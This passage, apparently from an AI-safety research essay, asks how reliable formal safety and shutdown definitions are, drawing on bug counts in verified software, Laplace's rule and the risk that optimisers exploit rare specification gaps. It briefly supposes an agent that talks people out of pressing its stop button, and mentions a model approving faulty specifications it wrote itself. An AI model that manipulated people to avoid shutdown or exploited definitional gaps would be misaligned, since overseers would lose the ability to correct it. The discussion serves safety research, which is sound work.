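It is easy to find a second formal definition for shutdown, but hard to interpret a difference between the two. When two descriptions of the seL4 kernel disagreed, the team could usually tell which was wrong because they knew roughly what the kernel was for. Thornley and *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, for example, disagree about whether an agent may cause its own shutdown. A proof that their definitions differ would confirm this disagreement without showing that either had made a mistake.

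The search for examples depends most on human judgement. Anyone can see that [42, 500] is not a sorted version of [42, 1, 500], but it is harder to judge an agent that never blocks its stop button but talks people out of pressing it, because its advice may sometimes be good. Dickson raises the same difficulty about misinformation, since a real photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Labelling the clear cases first would still help, because a definition that gets those wrong needs repair however people settle the others.

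### From bug counts to safety definitions

The IronSpec testers found specification bugs in six out of six verified systems. It is tempting to turn that into a prediction about the next specification. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for such predictions, gives

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

as the probability that the next case is faulty when s of the first n were. For six out of six, this is 7/8, or about 88%.

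The rule starts by treating every possible share of faulty systems, p, as equally likely. The chance of six faulty systems in a row is then the average of p⁶ over all values of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/7. For seven in a row, it is 1/8. The chance of a seventh, given the first six, is 1/8 divided by 1/7, or 7/8.

This number illustrates the formula but does not estimate the share of safety definitions that are faulty. The rule assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones. The six systems were not a random sample even of verified software, and none had a specification about AI safety. Other samples from the same literature give very different answers:

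| Sample | Faulty | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| IronSpec's verified systems | 6 of 6 | 88% |
| The same, plus the three distributed systems | 8 of 9 | 82% |
| Those nine, without the two doubtful cases | 6 of 9 | 64% |
| MutDafny's random sample of Dafny files | 5 of 24 | 23% |

The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Someone who began with the equivalent of eight earlier sound specifications would get 7/16, or about 44%, from the same six faulty systems. The faulty definitions of optimality and goal-directedness are not a better sample, because they are well known partly for their faults. A real estimate would need a random sample from a list of published safety definitions compiled without regard to known faults.

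The counts do support the weaker conclusion that expertise and a valid theorem are not enough reason to trust a safety definition. Experts with working code and machine-checked proofs still left faults in their specifications.

Safety definitions are likely to be worse than software specifications. A software specification can usually be compared with an implementation, and many of the known bugs were found because the two differed. In the AWS Encryption SDK, the code appeared to work even though the specification did not require it to. If an AI system finds its own way to satisfy a definition, there is no programmer whose common sense can make up for what the definition omits.

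Search makes even rare gaps in a specification dangerous. Suppose a specification wrongly accepts one plan in a million. A system that picks a plan at random will almost never pick a bad one. Another system uses the same specification but examines ten million independent plans and takes the one with the highest score. Suppose the wrongly accepted plans score highest because they skip a precaution that lowers the score. The chance that the second system finds at least one of them, and so chooses a bad plan, is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. An error rate measured on random plans is therefore a poor guide to how often a system that searches will choose a bad one.

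There are also reasons to expect safety definitions to do better. The stop-button rule fits on one line, whereas QBFT runs to thousands. Theorists can read a short definition without learning a large codebase, and they have an incentive to publish a counterexample. Repairs also take less work, since nobody has to rewrite a working system. Still, it took thirteen years for anyone to prove that AIXI's optimality theorem was trivial. A short statement can also depend on long definitions, as Nayebi's switch-access penalty does on his definition of "off".

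The people writing a definition can also search for its gaps before deployment. They can ask a capable model for the most absurd agent that satisfies the definition, or for two agents that the definition wrongly treats alike. They should not rely on the model's approval, since GPT-5.3-Codex approved some faulty specifications that it had written itself. A concrete counterexample is more useful because a person can check it without trusting the model.
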